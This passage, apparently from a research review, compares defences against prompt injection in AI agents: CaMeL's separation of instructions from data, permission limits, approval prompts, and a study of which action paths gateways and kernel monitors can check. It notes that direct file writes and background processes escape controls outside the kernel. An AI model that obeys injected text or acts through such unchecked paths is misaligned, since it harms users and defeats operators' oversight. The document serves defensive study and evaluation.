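This protection made the agents less useful. In a separate test with 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models, the average drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the program before seeing any data. CaMeL therefore could not add a step when a search result showed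 that the task needed one, as an ordinary agent could.

This trade-off may still be worthwhile for the strongest models, even though they rarely fell for the attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the attacks used in the test, and that stronger attacks by people who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large study. CaMeL's protection against added steps doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so rewording the attack shouldn't defeat it.

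*Twin Agent* says that this kind of separation can have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits for some tasks. It is best suited to work with predictable steps, such as paying approved invoices, and least suited to open-ended research.

### Permissions and approval

An operator can also limit the damage from an injection that works. Red Hat describes a rule that an agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send data out. So an agent that reads the web and sends email should have no access to private files. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar advice from Amazon's cloud business and SANS, a security training organisation. Both regard instructions in a prompt as mere suggestions and recommend denying every permission an operator hasn't explicitly granted.

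In Nandy's tests, giving each agent only the tools its role required eliminated attacks that gained extra privileges through another agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a defence that requires no changes to the agent and cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

Such results need testing against attackers who adapt. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) found only one such published test for a program that enforces permission rules. The program, Progent, withstood the attack, but the test used a single attack template.

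Permissions can't prevent every misuse of a tool that the agent needs. An email assistant must be able to send email, so an injection may make it send the wrong one. Asking the user to approve important actions can help. The three coding agents in Kim and colleagues' comparison asked for approval of some actions, while the three web agents didn't. But people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that asking whether to "continue" hides the actual decision. A request to approve a $4,000 payment to a new account gives the user a better chance of noticing an attack.

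### Which actions a control can check

A permission rule or guardrail is useful only if the action passes through it. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent can act and worked out which ones a control could check from different positions:

| Position of the control | Paths it can always check | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over HTTP | 1 of 15 | The full tool request |
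| Gateway that also handles local tools | 3 of 15 | The full tool request |
| The agent's own permission system | 5 of 15 | The tool, its inputs and the session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 of 15 in principle | Files and network addresses, but not the tool or session |

HTTP is the web's standard protocol, and the kernel is the core of the operating system. Toyoda and colleagues placed AISIX in the first row based on documentation. AISIX can check some other paths if the operator routes them through the gateway.

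Five paths escape every control outside the kernel. For example, a tool can write directly to a file, or a background process can continue after a control has approved the command that started it. Adding another gateway doesn't cover these paths, although it may provide more information about actions that already pass through one.

Toyoda and colleagues ran 15 test actions with each kind of control and used a separate kernel monitor to see what happened. When they combined the agent's permission system with a gateway, eight of the actions took effect without a check. ActPlane, a kernel-level product, missed eight of the 15, including every tool call. It could have checked more from its position in the kernel, but it lacked the necessary hooks, the points where it can intercept an action.

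The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the others come from analysis, not testing. The study also measured whether a control checked an action, but not whether its decision was correct. An operator who buys a gateway still needs to know which actions can bypass it, even if its guardrail detects every attack it checks.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Record against spam | Evidence for agents | Verdict |
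|---|---|---|---|
| Source identity and reputation | Useful, but weak against hijacked accounts | Signed messages and tracking of origins cut injections between agents by 91% (Nandy) | Carries over in part: tools and agents, but not pages with many authors |
| Allow lists | Let wanted bulk mail through | Blocked 97.0% of attacks and 3.6% of legitimate messages (Pal and colleagues) | Carries over to narrow tasks; untested on planted text |
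| Similarity lists | Caught copies until spammers varied them | Over 90% of templated attacks caught in English, but far fewer thorough rewrites | Carries over in part: repeated attacks |
| Counting copies | Exposed bulk mailings | One injection may be enough | Does not carry over to targeted attacks |
| Rate limits and account costs | Made bulk sending less profitable | Effect on attackers unmeasured | Carries over to direct attacks, but not planted text |
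| Layered scoring | Kept inboxes usable when text filters failed | Four defences cut attack success from 31.2% to 4.2% (Nandy) | Carries over if the layers use different evidence |
| Screening parts separately | Reduced the effect of padding | More passages mean more false matches; little evidence on long documents | Carries over in part |
| Separating instructions from data | No close counterpart | CaMeL cut attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%; agents completed 21.6 points fewer tasks in another test (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | New; best for predictable tasks |
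| Limiting permissions | No close counterpart | Role-limited tools ended privilege escalation in one test (Nandy) | New; works only on paths the control can check |
| Confirming important actions | No close counterpart | Frequent requests tire users (Kim and colleagues) | New; best kept for rare, costly actions |
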